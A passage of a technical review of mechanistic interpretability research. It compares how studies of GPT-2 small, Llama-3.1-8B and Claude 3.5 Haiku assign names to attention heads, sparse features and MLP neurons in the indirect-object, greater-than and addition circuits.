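The S-inhibition heads lower the score of "John" indirectly, by writing into the name movers' queries, the part of the attention calculation that determines what a head looks for. When Wang and colleagues patched this path for all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

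S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name is the repeated one and one about where it first stood. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' output from altered sentences. Let $s_{pos}$ be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name's place. Let $s_{tok}$ be 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The logit difference was then close to

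$$2.31\, s_{pos} + 0.99\, s_{tok}$$

With both signals intact, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. With the position inverted and an unrelated name, the formula gives −2.31, and the measured value was −1.96. So position matters more than twice as much as the name.

Wang and colleagues traced the position signal to the duplicate token and induction heads but could not determine what it consisted of. Adding words at the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56), which ruled out absolute position. They expected the signal to be mainly the distance between S1 and S2.

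Some of the names fit their heads better than others. An induction head normally helps predict whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared, which in this sentence would be "went". Here the S-inhibition heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. The label "backup name mover" describes when heads become important more than what they do. Wang and colleagues found these heads by knocking out all three name movers, which lowered the logit difference by only 5% because other heads compensated. They kept the eight unclassified heads with an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, head 11.2 is biased towards "John", and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

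Which heads belong to the circuit is also less certain than the table suggests. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, was about as faithful as the full one. When Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove from both the circuit and the model, they found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly the entire original logit difference.

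### What happened to the MLP blocks

Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads because the task requires moving information between tokens, which only heads do. They did not intervene on MLP blocks in any of the experiments that established the circuit. When they measured its faithfulness, they ablated only heads and let all 12 MLP blocks run as usual, so the 87% they reported is the performance of 26 heads and those blocks together. Excluding biases, the 26 heads have about 5 million parameters and the MLP blocks about 57 million.

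The arrows between heads also include effects that pass through MLP blocks. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from one head to another, they held the other heads fixed but recalculated the MLP blocks in between. The diagram therefore shows a direct connection between two heads even if an MLP block transforms the first head's output before it reaches the second.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues briefly checked the MLP blocks. Knocking out the first block reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model gave "John" the higher logit. Knocking out any other single block had little effect, but knocking out the other eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

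The model thus seems able to do without any one of the later blocks, but not without all of them. Similarly, it could lose all three name movers and still perform well. In that case Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that compensated and named them, but they left the equivalent work on MLP blocks for the future. Removing eleven blocks is a crude intervention that could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to names, so the result doesn't show that any particular block has a role specific to this task. But it does mean the heads alone are not a complete explanation.

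### Features that depend on the order of the names

Ge and colleagues included the MLP blocks in their graph. They used SAEs for the outputs of attention layers and transcoders for MLP blocks, so features from either could become nodes. To find the circuit for a prompt, they worked backward from the output and scored each feature by multiplying its activation by its gradient. The usual procedure scores the whole graph and then discards the features with low scores. Ge and colleagues instead discarded each low-scoring feature as soon as the backward pass reached it, so effects that passed through it did not count toward the scores of earlier features. On 20 IOI prompts, this recovered more of the logit than the usual procedure did with the same number of features.

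They then matched four types of feature to attention heads:

| Feature type in Ge and colleagues | Matching heads | Class in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9 | name mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) |
| Association | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | induction (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) |
| Preceding | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 | previous token (2.2, 4.11) |

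Ge and colleagues describe their circuits as strongly consistent with the earlier one. Seven of their ten heads appear in it. The exceptions are 7.6, 3.2 and 4.1, although "4.1" could be a misprint for 4.11. Some disagreement is to be expected, because Ge and colleagues studied two prompts in detail while Wang and colleagues averaged over many.

Three of the original classes have no counterpart in the table: negative name movers, backup name movers and duplicate token heads. The method probably explains the absence of the first two, but there is no equally obvious explanation for the third. Ge and colleagues kept only features whose score exceeded a positive threshold, which removes any feature that lowers the logit of "Mary", as negative name movers do. They also didn't knock anything out, so the backup name movers had no damage to compensate for.

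The two prompts differed only in the order of the first two names. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the feature circuit works roughly as follows:

1. At "Mary", a Preceding feature records that the token before it was "and". Together with features for "Mary" itself, this produces a Consecutive Entity feature, which marks the second name in a pair.
2. At the second "John", an Induction feature finds the first "John" and picks up the token that followed it, "and". The model now has a record that the repeated name came before "and".
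3. At "to", an Association feature uses this record to look for the name that came after "and".
4. The name mover heads match that search to the Consecutive Entity feature at "Mary" and copy the name.

This doesn't work if "Mary" comes first, because "Mary" then doesn't follow "and". In that prompt, a Centered Entity feature marks "Mary" as a name likely to be important. At the second "John", Induction features indicate that the first "John" completed a pair joined by "and", and the Association features at "to" search for a Centered Entity instead. This search is less specific, because the model hasn't reached "and" when it processes "Mary", so the Centered Entity feature can't record that "Mary" belongs to a pair. Another prominent name earlier in the text could match equally well.

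The head labels are the same for both orders, and Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of both kinds. This average hid a difference that is visible when the circuits are described by features. Ge and colleagues say that the two circuits consist of completely different features, but their appendix lists several that play the same role in both, including those for "John", "and" and "Mary". The circuits differ mainly in the features that mark "Mary" and those used to find that name.

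The new labels also describe some of the same heads differently. "S-inhibition" suggests that 7.3 and 8.10 turn attention away from "John", while "Association" suggests that they turn it towards a name with a certain property. Both can be true, because turning attention towards the name after "and" also turns it away from the name before it.

The contribution of the MLP blocks is less clear. Preceding, Induction, Association and Name Mover features all depend on information from other tokens, so heads must help produce them. A Consecutive Entity feature combines two facts already available at one token, which an MLP block could do. But Ge and colleagues match their named types only to heads. They also call their interpretation of the graph non-rigorous. It rests on reading the features on two prompts, without an experiment that changes "and".

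### What the position signal turned out to be

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, supplied that experiment. They trained an SAE for each attention layer of GPT-2 small on the outputs of its 12 heads, placed side by side, before the layer's output matrix mixes them. Each head fills its own 64 entries of the resulting vector of 768. A feature's direction therefore divides into 12 segments, one for each head, and the length of a segment shows how strongly that head writes the feature. For feature $i$ and head $k$, the share is

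$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_{j} \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is the segment for head $k$. If the segments for two heads have lengths of 0.8 and 0.6 and the others are zero, the shares are 57% and 43%. A feature can thus belong to several heads at once, and one head can contribute to many features.

To find the position signal, Kissane and colleagues looked at layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's four induction heads. They rewrote the layer's output as a sum of features plus an error term, then set one feature at a time to zero. For three features, this notably lowered the average logit difference. All three were active on repeated tokens whose earlier occurrence came just before or just after "and". They therefore hypothesized that the "position" in the position signal is the repeated name's place relative to "and".

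They tested this in the original model, without the SAEs. In both tests they ran the model on an altered sentence and copied the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" into the run on the normal sentence. They then measured how much of the logit difference remained, on a scale where setting those outputs to zero gives 0%.

In one test, they replaced all the names and added text at the beginning and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The name stayed on the same side of "and", and 93% of the logit difference remained. In the other, they only replaced the word "and" with "alongside", and 43% remained.

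The first result counts strongly against the distance between S1 and S2, which Wang and colleagues had expected to be the main part of the signal. The second makes it unlikely that the heads simply record whether a name came first or second, since that order was the same with "alongside". But 43% is well above zero, so the claim that the signal consists entirely of a name's position relative to "and" is probably too strong. The model may treat "alongside" as a weak version of "and", or some of the signal may not depend on the conjunction.

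All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates join the two names with "and". The name before "and" is therefore always the first name, so averaging over the templates can't distinguish a name's position from its relation to "and". Attention patterns didn't help either, because they showed that the induction heads attend from S2 to S1+1 but not what the heads read there. The name "induction head" correctly describes where these heads attend, but it doesn't describe the content they pass on.

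Kissane and colleagues also found that the name "backup name mover", given to head 10.2 in the original circuit, covers only a small part of what the head does. Its features suggested that it also copies digits in text such as "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8" and helps complete the random-looking strings at the ends of web addresses. Sentences about Mary and John alone would not have revealed either behavior. When the researchers removed each head in layer 10 in turn, removing 10.2 did the most damage to both digit copying and web address completion.

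However, the researchers could not name any part of an MLP block with this analysis. The SAEs cover only attention outputs, and the tool for tracing a feature back to earlier features works only between attention layers, because it relies on a linear calculation that the MLP nonlinearity prevents.

### Directions inside a head

It is also possible to divide a head without training an auxiliary network. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used singular value decomposition, a standard method that rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. They applied it to the QK circuit, which decides where a head attends. In GPT-2 small this gives at most 64 pieces per head. Before the softmax, the score that decides how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ becomes

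$$A'_{ij} = \sum_{k} \sigma_k \left(x_i \cdot u_k\right)\left(v_k \cdot x_j\right)$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are a pair of directions and $\sigma_k$ is a fixed strength. (The vectors have one additional entry to account for biases.) A piece contributes a large positive amount if the attending token has a strong component along $u_k$ and the attended token has one of the same sign along $v_k$.

Franco and Crovella decide which pieces matter by setting aside the largest group whose contributions add up to zero or less. Suppose a head had six pieces contributing 8, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −2, for a score of 13. The last four add up to zero, so the rule treats them as noise and attributes the score to the first two. In the real heads, the rule usually left 20 pieces or fewer, and often only two or three.

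The number of pieces a head used was consistent with its label. Head 4.11, a previous token head, used mainly one, which may be enough to recognise that two tokens are adjacent. Head 3.0, a duplicate token head, used many, as expected, because telling whether two tokens are identical requires comparing them in every respect. The S-inhibition head 8.6 regularly used about six. Name mover head 9.9 used more, and the signal it responds to in the tokens it could attend to differed enough in strength to separate names cleanly from other words.

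Franco and Crovella then traced connections on 256 prompts. They started from the three name movers, measured how much each earlier head wrote along the directions that mattered, and repeated this for the heads that contributed most. They then kept only the most frequent connections. Of the heads in the resulting circuit, 52% were also in the original circuit, and the resulting circuit included 69% of the heads it was meant to recover. Eight of the original circuit's backup and negative name movers are in layers 10 and 11, so a trace going backward from head 10.0 could not reach them.

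The trace also contained active heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't discussed. Head 2.8 attends to the verb, such as "gave", and feeds into heads 4.11 and 8.6. Head 4.3 attends to the preposition at the end of the prompt and the token before it. Franco and Crovella describe where these heads attend but don't name them. They tested individual connections by removing or strengthening the relevant component of a head's output. Removing it usually made the model worse at the task and strengthening it usually helped, even though a typical local change altered the length of the residual vector by less than 1%. They too left MLP blocks for future work.

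Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied the same kind of decomposition more widely, to both the QK and OV halves of each head and to the input and output matrices of each MLP block. They gave every direction a mask between 0 and 1. A direction works as usual when its mask is 1. When the mask is 0, a direction in an OV or MLP matrix receives the activation from a corrupted prompt instead, while a direction in a QK matrix is removed. They then trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few directions as possible.

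For IOI, only a small subset of the directions in the name mover heads contributed much to performance. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that a name mover head contains several overlapping subfunctions and that researchers should stop treating it as indivisible. The result supports the label "name mover" because these heads were again important, but it also suggests that the label covers several operations.

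The directions depend on the method as well as the model, though. Singular value decomposition always returns orthogonal directions, but a model that represents more than 64 concepts in 64 dimensions can't make them all orthogonal. One concept may therefore involve several singular directions, and one direction may contribute to several concepts. Franco and Crovella expect this and don't claim that each direction has its own meaning.

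It is also harder to give a separate function to a direction in an MLP block's input matrix than to one in an OV matrix, although a mask can show that the direction matters. With attention fixed, the contributions of the directions in an OV matrix add up, but the MLP block's nonlinearity prevents this for the directions in its input matrix.

### Which names carried over

The label "name mover" carried over best from heads to features and directions. Ge and colleagues matched their Name Mover features to two of the three original name mover heads, and Franco and Crovella found in their trace that head 9.9 responds to names. Ahmad and colleagues split these heads further but kept the label. "Previous token" also carried over. Its counterpart among features is the Preceding features, and the signal in head 4.11 is nearly one-dimensional.

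The later analyses mostly found the S-inhibition heads again but described them differently. The name "induction" stayed the same, but the features specify that the heads pick up a relation to "and", whereas the original account gave only a position. Duplicate token heads reappeared in the analysis of directions but not in the feature circuit. Analyses using other units gave the least support for negative and backup name movers, mainly because the later methods were poorly suited to finding them.

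None of the analyses names an MLP block or neuron, and most could not have done so. Some of Ge and colleagues' features may describe the output of MLP blocks, and Ahmad and colleagues include MLP directions in their search, but the parts with recognisable names are still heads or features matched to heads.

The task itself also favours heads. In a simplified version, the input is only three names, two of them the same, and the model has to output the other one. Two attention heads at the last position can solve this without an MLP block. One attends equally to the first two names and adds 1 to the score of each. The other attends equally to all three and subtracts 1/3 from a name's score each time the name occurs. For the input "Mary John John", "Mary" scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, "John" scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and every other name scores 0. The scores are the same if the first two names are swapped.

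GPT-2 small doesn't solve the full task with attention heads alone, since it fails without its MLP blocks. It also has to recognise which words are names and that the next word should be one. But the central step, finding the name that occurs once and copying it, consists of comparing tokens and moving information between them, so a researcher who studies only this task will find many roles for heads, whichever unit they choose. The lack of named MLP parts is therefore weak evidence about how MLP blocks behave in tasks where a model has to calculate something new from the text.

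## Greater-than and addition, where MLP units receive names

The sentence "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32. That number doesn't appear in the text, so a model can't copy it as it can copy "Mary". It has to find the starting year and then favour larger numbers. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) investigated how GPT-2 small does this. Others have since studied this behaviour in the same model with transcoder and CLT features. In these studies, and in similar work on addition, parts of MLPs have recognisable roles.

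### Heads find the year, MLP blocks compare

Hanna and colleagues generated sentences from one template, using 120 nouns such as "war" and "dynasty" and starting years from 02 to 98 within a century. They scored the model by the probability it gives to valid years minus the probability it gives to invalid ones:

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

Here $YY$ stands for the last two digits of the starting year. If the model puts 85% of its probability on later years, 5% on the same or earlier years and 10% on other words, its score is 0.80. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 sentences.

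To find the circuit, they used path patching with sentences whose starting year ends in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, including many wrong answers, and the score falls. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they searched the 12 MLP blocks as well as the 144 heads. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the strongest direct effects on the logits.

An MLP block can't read the starting year from an earlier token, so the researchers next looked for the heads that supply it. MLP 9 depended on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. The circuit's heads attend to the starting year and copy it to the end of the sentence. When the researchers converted the heads' outputs into logits, the starting year scored highest of all tokens in the vocabulary. But 32 is a wrong answer after 1732, so another part of the model has to turn "32" into "more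 than 32".

Hanna and colleagues drew a heatmap of each MLP block's contribution, with a row for each starting year and a column for each possible answer. Each cell's colour shows whether the block raises or lowers that answer's logit. For MLPs 9 and 10, the raised answers form a triangle on one side of the diagonal, as expected for greater-than. MLP 11 raises the logits of roughly the first 50 years after the starting year, so it also disfavours implausibly long wars. The heatmap for MLP 8 has a diagonal but no triangle.

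The researchers then measured how much performance fell when they patched each block's direct path to the logits, and how much it fell when they patched only its paths through the other MLP blocks.

| Block | Drop from direct path | Drop from paths through other MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | not given | none possible |

MLP 8 mostly prepares information for later blocks, while MLP 10 mostly affects the answer directly. These roles are more specific than the ones MLP blocks had in the account of Mary and John, but researchers still refer to the blocks by layer number and haven't given them functional names like "name mover".

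To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the original sentences only to the paths in the circuit and the "01" sentences to everything else. The score was 0.727, most of the original 0.817. When they did the reverse, it fell to −0.366. They also traced the circuit back to the input and found that MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0 process the starting year before the later heads copy it.

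The circuit also works for some other prompts, such as price ranges, but the name "greater-than" overstates its ability. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the correct completion is a smaller number, but GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and predicts a larger one. The researchers concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers. It may even be a lookup table in which the MLPs have memorised which years come after which.

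### Why no single neuron computes greater-than

Within MLP 10, Hanna and colleagues patched each of the 3,072 neurons separately. Most had almost no effect. For the important ones they drew the same kind of heatmap, in which the cell for starting year $YY$ and answer $y$ has the value

$$M_{YY,\,y} = a(YY)\,(w \cdot u_y)$$

where $a(YY)$ is the neuron's activation, $w$ is its output column and $u_y$ is the unembedding vector for the answer. The starting year affects only the activation. Every row of the heatmap is therefore the same profile, made stronger, weaker or negative. Greater-than needs a cut-off that moves from row to row, which one neuron can't provide.

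Several neurons together can produce the correct cut-off for different starting years. Suppose one neuron is active only when the starting year is 30 and raises the scores of all answers above 30, while another does the same for 60. Neither neuron works for both starting years, but their sum does.

The real neurons are less regular. The fourth most important neuron raises the scores of later years whatever the starting year is. The tenth lowers the scores of all the answers, but only when the starting year is in roughly the last ten of the century. The summed output of the top ten neurons roughly implements greater-than, and the sum of the top 100 or 200 does so more sharply. The operation that gave the block its role therefore belongs to a group of neurons, none of which could be called a "greater-than neuron" on its own.

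### A benchmark made from the heads

Researchers who automate circuit discovery often use circuits found by hand as the reference answer. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the greater-than circuit this way in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. Their method splits a head's output into a part specific to the prompt and a part typical of other prompts, then tracks both through the rest of the model to measure how much the specific part affects the answer.

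They compared the heads their method selected with a reference list of eight: 5.1, 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. Seven of these are the heads listed above, and Hanna and colleagues don't mention the eighth, 6.1, in their main account of the circuit. The reference list contains no MLP blocks, so it leaves out the four that carry out the comparison.

Hsu and colleagues report an average ROC AUC of 97% on three tasks. This number is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen head from the reference list above a randomly chosen head outside it. A method that had no way of noticing MLP 10 could score just as well. They also measured how well different circuits perform the task, on the same scale as before:

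| What remains of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.817 |
| Eight reference heads and all MLP blocks | 0.768 |
| Original circuit, with most MLP blocks ablated | 0.727 |
| Heads found by the new method and all MLP blocks | 0.761 |

Removing all but eight of the 144 heads reduces performance by only 0.049, but the MLP blocks that compare the years are still running. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that this makes their result and the original "not directly comparable", and that their reference circuit differs from the one Hanna and colleagues found. Their reported circuit sizes also count only heads. They list their best greater-than circuit as 5.5% of the full model, but this means about 8 of 144 heads and excludes the 12 MLP blocks that the circuit needs.

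Their score of −2.095 with all heads ablated is clearly wrong, because the scale stops at −1. It is probably a copying error, since the same number appears for a different task with a different scale. If they also used it as the baseline for faithfulness, the new method's circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.98 (2.856/2.912), compared with 0.93 (0.761/0.817) for a baseline of zero.

They left out MLPs to make the results "comparable to prior work". They say that the method can handle MLPs and call this a promising direction. The omission therefore came from a convention about which nodes to compare, not from a finding about GPT-2 or a technical limit of the method. This convention excluded MLPs even from the analysis of a task that researchers had chosen partly because MLPs are central to it.

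### Transcoder features in MLP 10

Dunefsky and colleagues re-examined MLP 10 using transcoder features. On a single prompt, their method scored features in MLP 10 highly and traced them back through head 9.1 to earlier features. These results matched the original circuit.

They then ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit starting year, and looked at the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most. The strongest inputs to these features through head 9.1 came from MLP 0 features that respond to two-digit numbers. The part of this connection that depends only on the weights also pointed to two-digit numbers. This is fairly strong evidence of a specific link, because only 100 of the vocabulary's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

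For each feature in MLP 10, Dunefsky and colleagues plotted two curves over the years from 00 to 99. One shows how much each starting year would activate the feature through this route, and the other shows how much the feature raises or lowers each answer. For the three features that varied most, the years that activate the feature come just before the answers it raises. They suggest that the block approximates greater-than with a few such features, each responding to a range of years and promoting the years that follow. These features resemble the invented pair of neurons above more closely than the actual neurons do.

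To compare features with neurons, they kept only a given number of one or the other in MLP 10 and set the rest to zero. When they kept fewer than 24, features preserved more of the model's performance than neurons did. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raises all two-digit answers about equally and so adds little information about which are valid. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original block's performance.

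The features therefore gave a shorter description, but the comparison may have favored them. Dunefsky and colleagues chose both features and neurons by how much their activations varied, whereas Hanna and colleagues had ranked neurons by how much patching them damaged the answer. A neuron's activation can vary a lot without affecting the answer much, so Dunefsky and colleagues may not have compared the features with the best available neurons.

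The names changed with the unit of analysis. The block "computes greater-than", while the features are described as detectors for ranges of years. Both accounts describe head 9.1 as the part that brings the year to the end of the sentence.

### Cross-layer features and numbers that aren't greater

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied the CLT method of Ameisen and colleagues to the task. Goodfire trained a CLT with 49,152 features per layer (589,824 in total) on GPT-2 small. On average, 79 features were active at a time, and the company reports a token accuracy of 59%, in line with the earlier CLTs.

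The researchers drew an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They took the 16 features that most influenced each of the ten highest-scoring answers. They then ran about 100 prompts with different starting years and made a heatmap for each feature, as Hanna and colleagues had done for neurons. Finally, they selected the features with the clearest or most interesting patterns by hand.

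Some of these features promote large numbers. One in layer 8 raises answers above 12, particularly those above 60. The starting year makes little difference, so it still promotes 62 after 1790. Another is active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promotes answers from 10 to about 30. A third is active only for 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. Another promotes small numbers, although it ranked 14th of 137 by influence.

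Other features have no obvious connection to size. A parity feature promotes even answers after odd starting years, another feature promotes multiples of five, and a third often promotes answers ending in 2 after years ending in 1.

Goodfire found that some of its most influential features depended less on the starting year than the neurons in the original study did. This contrast is probably smaller than it seems. A caption describes three of the original neurons as showing "clear greater-than behavior", but Hanna and colleagues wrote that no individual neuron computes greater-than, and that many of the top ten contribute about the same whatever the starting year. The heatmaps for CLT features also have the same mathematical limit as those for neurons. Goodfire multiplied the sum of each feature's output vectors by the feature's activation, so the starting year can change the strength of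 a feature's profile but not its shape. A feature that is equally active for all years will have identical rows, but it can still be useful in combination with others.

Using a single prompt also influenced which features the researchers found. Features that help predict years after 1711 are likely to have cut-offs near 11, while those that matter only after 1770 may never appear. Goodfire acknowledges that combining many prompts might remove distracting features and reveal a cleaner circuit. It also warns that this way of measuring a feature's effect on the logits was designed for ordinary transformers and might not suit CLTs.

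A feature's heatmap and the passages that activated it most strongly sometimes suggested different labels. The feature that responds only to 11 in the heatmap is active in ordinary text before many small numbers, after a range of inputs. The parity feature is most active before the second half of a contrast, such as "cons" in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, and that odd and even are one example. That is a bold reading of a few kinds of example, but it shows how much a label can depend on where researchers look, since "parity feature" would seem complete from the heatmap alone.

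### Addition as rules, lookups and rotations

Researchers have also named MLP units in the circuits for addition, mostly in larger models. Unlike greater-than, addition has only one correct answer, so a model can't solve it with just a rough preference for large numbers.

Nikankin and colleagues (2025) studied individual neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as small sets of neurons that apply heuristics, such as detecting whether a number falls within a certain range. In this account, each neuron detects a simple pattern in the input and increases support for the answers that fit. The correct answer receives the most combined support, although no individual neuron performs addition.

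Ameisen and colleagues described addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku with CLT features. They gave the model every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded each feature's activity in a 100 by 100 grid, called an operand plot. A horizontal or vertical stripe means that the feature responds to one of the two numbers, and a diagonal stripe means that it responds to their sum. Regularly spaced dots mean that it responds to a particular pair of final digits, and they called these features lookup table features. For 36 + 59, one of them responds to the final digits 6 and 9 and activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the sum, and together the two paths produce 95.

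Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how models represent the numbers themselves. They found that the vectors for numbers form a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ sits at the angle

$$\theta_T(n) = \frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as on a clock face. With a period of 10, the number 22 is at 72°, the same position as 2, 12 and 32, so this circle gives only the last digit. With a period of 100, 22 is at 79.2°, a position it shares with no other number below 100. Neighbouring numbers are easy to confuse on that circle because they are only 3.6° apart, but they are on opposite sides of a circle with period 2. The model uses the short periods to separate nearby numbers and the long ones to choose among numbers that share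 a position on the smaller circles.

These three accounts describe different things: neurons that apply rules, features that look up answers, and vectors that rotate. A later study of specific neurons helps show that the accounts don't necessarily conflict.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They compared these with questions about weekdays and hours and with ordinary sums. The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of 12 positions as one might expect, given that months repeat every 12.

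The evidence came from patching a small subspace of the residual stream that contains the result. The researchers trained a method to find this subspace, so that swapping its contents between two prompts swaps their answers. When they copied the result from the question about August into an ordinary addition prompt, the model answered 14. Using the same procedure, they found that in many cases where the model had named the wrong month, it had still calculated the sum correctly. The model calculated the sum at the final token, in the MLP block of layer 18.

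To find the neurons responsible, they measured how much of each neuron's output vector $d$ lies in the subspace for the sum:

$$\omega = \frac{\|R^T d\|}{\|d\|}$$

The columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. For addition, the subspace has 16 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream, so a random vector would have an $\omega$ of about $\sqrt{16/4096}$, or 0.06. Feucht and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4, and 28 neurons passed, about 0.2% of the block. With one exception, the neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

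Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting all the other neurons in the block to zero lowered it only to 86%. The remaining errors mostly involved two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons that represent longer periods. Both tests left all other layers intact, so the 28 neurons explain most of what one block contributes, but not the model's entire method of addition. The researchers did not investigate how later layers turn 14 into February, and they don't assume that other models work the same way.

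The neurons divide into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle for its period, and its neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the correct angle. Two of the neurons handle parity, one for odd sums and the other for even sums. Removing only these two shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, as expected from the argument about short periods.

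A neuron in Llama has two sets of input weights, and the model multiplies their results. Many of the 28 neurons use one set for each of the numbers to be added. For example, on questions about hours, one set of weights in a neuron from the period-5 group responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. This neuron could be called a heuristic, because it detects a simple pattern in the numbers, or an entry in a lookup table, because 0 + 1 = 1 is a fact about remainders. It is also part of a rotation, because its output contributes to an angle on a circle. At least for this neuron, the three accounts seem to describe different aspects of the same calculation. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not work this way, since it is a different model and nobody has compared the two directly.

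### Whether the grid explains the names

Nearly all these studies plot MLP units against the full range of numbers in the task. A reader can see a triangle for greater-than, or stripes for odd numbers and multiples of five. This suggests that researchers named MLP units here because a grid makes the units' behavior visible, as attention patterns do for heads.

Researchers usually can't predict how an MLP block's output will change across prompts. But the greater-than task has only about 100 starting years and 100 answers, so they can try every case, and then even a whole block shows a readable pattern. Several of the labels do little more than describe how the plot looks. A "parity feature" has alternating stripes, and a "lookup table feature" has regularly spaced dots.

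The triangle for MLP 10 is visible because the years are in numerical order. If someone shuffled them along both axes, the triangle would turn into scattered cells, although the block would be doing the same thing. Researchers could make a grid of 100 first names for the task with Mary and John, but no order of names would make a similar rule form a visible shape.

Like an attention pattern, though, an operand plot doesn't show what the component writes. It shows only when a neuron is active, so Feucht and colleagues had to examine the output weights separately to establish that the groups write to circles with matching periods. The heatmaps for greater-than avoid this problem because one axis is the answer.

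The grids also played little part in finding the units. Hanna and colleagues identified MLPs 8 to 11 by patching, and Feucht and colleagues selected their 28 neurons by the direction of their output weights. Both used the grids to help explain units that these methods had already shown to be important.

Shilov and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they named groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without any grids. They recorded the most influential neurons in each layer on about ten million prompts and searched for neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance. For each group, they checked whether removing it changed the model's prediction, and whether the prediction stayed the same when they kept the group but removed nearly all the other neurons in the same layers.

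This produced a group of eight neurons for addition in layers 18 and 19. One of the prompts it affects is "are 43 active cases (40 at the border and". The model normally continues with "three" (88% probability), but without the group its top prediction is "four". Another group has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers could label these groups by reading the prompts and seeing what went wrong when they removed the neurons, so naming neurons does not require a grid, even when the task involves numbers.

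The search drew partly on earlier findings, since the researchers added 500,000 prompts chosen for behaviours already known to depend on few neurons. It also explained only part of what the model does, because a group accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on just 10.3% of new prompts.

These labels are also less detailed than those from the grids. "Addition" describes what is lost when all eight neurons are removed, but not what each one does. Feucht and colleagues could say that one neuron responds to odd sums and another to even sums because they had plotted both against the numbers. The grid seems to affect how specific an MLP unit's name is more than whether the unit gets one.

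The effect of the heatmap is harder to separate from the effect of the task. Two heads are enough to solve the simplified version of the task with Mary and John, but in greater-than the heads supply the starting year and the model still needs MLPs to favour later years. Researchers who included MLPs were therefore likely to find a role for them, with or without a heatmap. But in the benchmark of Hsu and colleagues, which had the same model, behaviour and available heatmaps, the MLPs went unnamed because only heads could be nodes.

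## Induction and multiple choice, where feature graphs leave attention unexplained

Attribution graphs have the opposite gap to the benchmark of Hsu and colleagues, because the graphs' nodes are MLP features and attention heads appear only as part of the edges. This gap matters most in tasks where the hard part is selecting which tokens to attend to, such as induction and multiple-choice questions. Researchers had named the heads involved in both tasks before anyone drew a feature graph.

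### A graph that leads from "Sally" to "Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In Elhage and colleagues' 2021 account of induction, a previous token head records at the first "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt", and an induction head at the second "Aunt" uses that record to find "Sally" and copy it. The rule doesn't depend on particular words, and the heads also continued repeated sequences of random tokens.

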